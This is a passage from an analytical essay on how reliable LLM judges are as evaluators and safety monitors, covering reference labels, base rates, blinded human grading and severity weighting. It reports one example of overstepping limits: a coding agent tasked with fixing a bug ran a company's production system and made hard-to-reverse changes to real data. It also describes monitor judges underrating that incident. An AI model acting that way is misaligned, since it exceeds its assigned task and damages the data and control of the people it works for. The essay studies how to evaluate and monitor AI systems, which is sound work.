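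A developer who disputes a reference label should be able to have other experts grade the item without seeing the existing label. If they disagree, the evaluator can report the item as unsettled or calculate the score under each label. It should not count the item as an error by either the judge or the developer's model.

Some evaluators use models to create the reference labels. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 judges on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, most of them real sessions into which an AI editor had inserted a failure. The judges rated the failure's severity from 1 to 10. Several models set the reference scores in stages, with access to details of the inserted failure that the judges did not have.

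Apollo Research warns that testing judges against a reference set by other models is circular, because a judge scores well by agreeing with those models. Its staff adjusted the process for setting the reference until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed, which is reassuring but is not an independent test. Two of the judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with each other more closely than any judge agreed with the reference. If the judges share tendencies with the models that set the reference, they will score well for having those tendencies.

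Human labels need safeguards too. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians graded responses without knowing which model had written them or what the LLM judges had decided. The researchers also built a set with extra violations to measure sensitivity. At the rate in the invented audit, finding 100 violations by labelling random responses would take about 2,900 gradings. The researchers chose their set without looking at the judges' verdicts. This is essential because an evaluator who collects violations only from responses a judge has flagged will leave out the ones the judge missed, and the judge's sensitivity will look perfect.

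### Whether this verdict is wrong

A developer contesting one flag needs to know how often the judge's flags are right. In the invented audit, 31 of 60 were right, or about 52%. The developer may instead hear that the judge passes 97% of safe responses, which doesn't measure how likely a flag is to be right. The judge's passes are right 99.7% of the time. The accuracy of its flags also depends on how common violations are. If 20% of the responses were violations, the same judge's flags would be right about 88% of the time.

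Even the 52% is an average over the 60 flags. One flagged response might contain working instructions for a weapon, and another might be a history lesson that mentions one, so the two are not equally likely to be violations. The objection to judging a single response by the average resembles the one in *Crawford*, where the Court refused to let a finding of reliability replace the testing of a particular witness's statement. The error rate still helps the developer, because it shows that a flag from this judge is weak evidence until somebody has checked the response.

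A judge that is usually accurate can still be well off in a single case, as one of Apollo Research's examples shows. A coding agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a company's full production system, making changes to real data that were hard to reverse. The reference score for seriousness was 8, though the researchers considered 7 defensible. Claude Opus 4.8, which was typically within about a point of the reference across the whole dataset, gave it 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. A company that reviewed only incidents scoring 7 or more would therefore have reviewed this one if it used GPT-5.5 as its judge, but not if it used either Claude model.

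Averages also treat all mistakes as equally important. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, give the example of a patient who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin. High oxygen levels during an operation can cause fatal lung damage in these patients, even years later. If a system misses the drug in the patient's notes, that counts as one omission, the same as a harmless one.

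Clegg and colleagues suggest giving more weight to serious errors and sending critical verdicts to a person when automated evaluators disagree. The proposal is about how to argue that a system is safe, and the paper does not show that following it would catch enough mistakes. Panels of LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so a dangerous error may produce no disagreement at all. For verdicts with serious consequences, people would also need to check some of the cases on which the judges agree.
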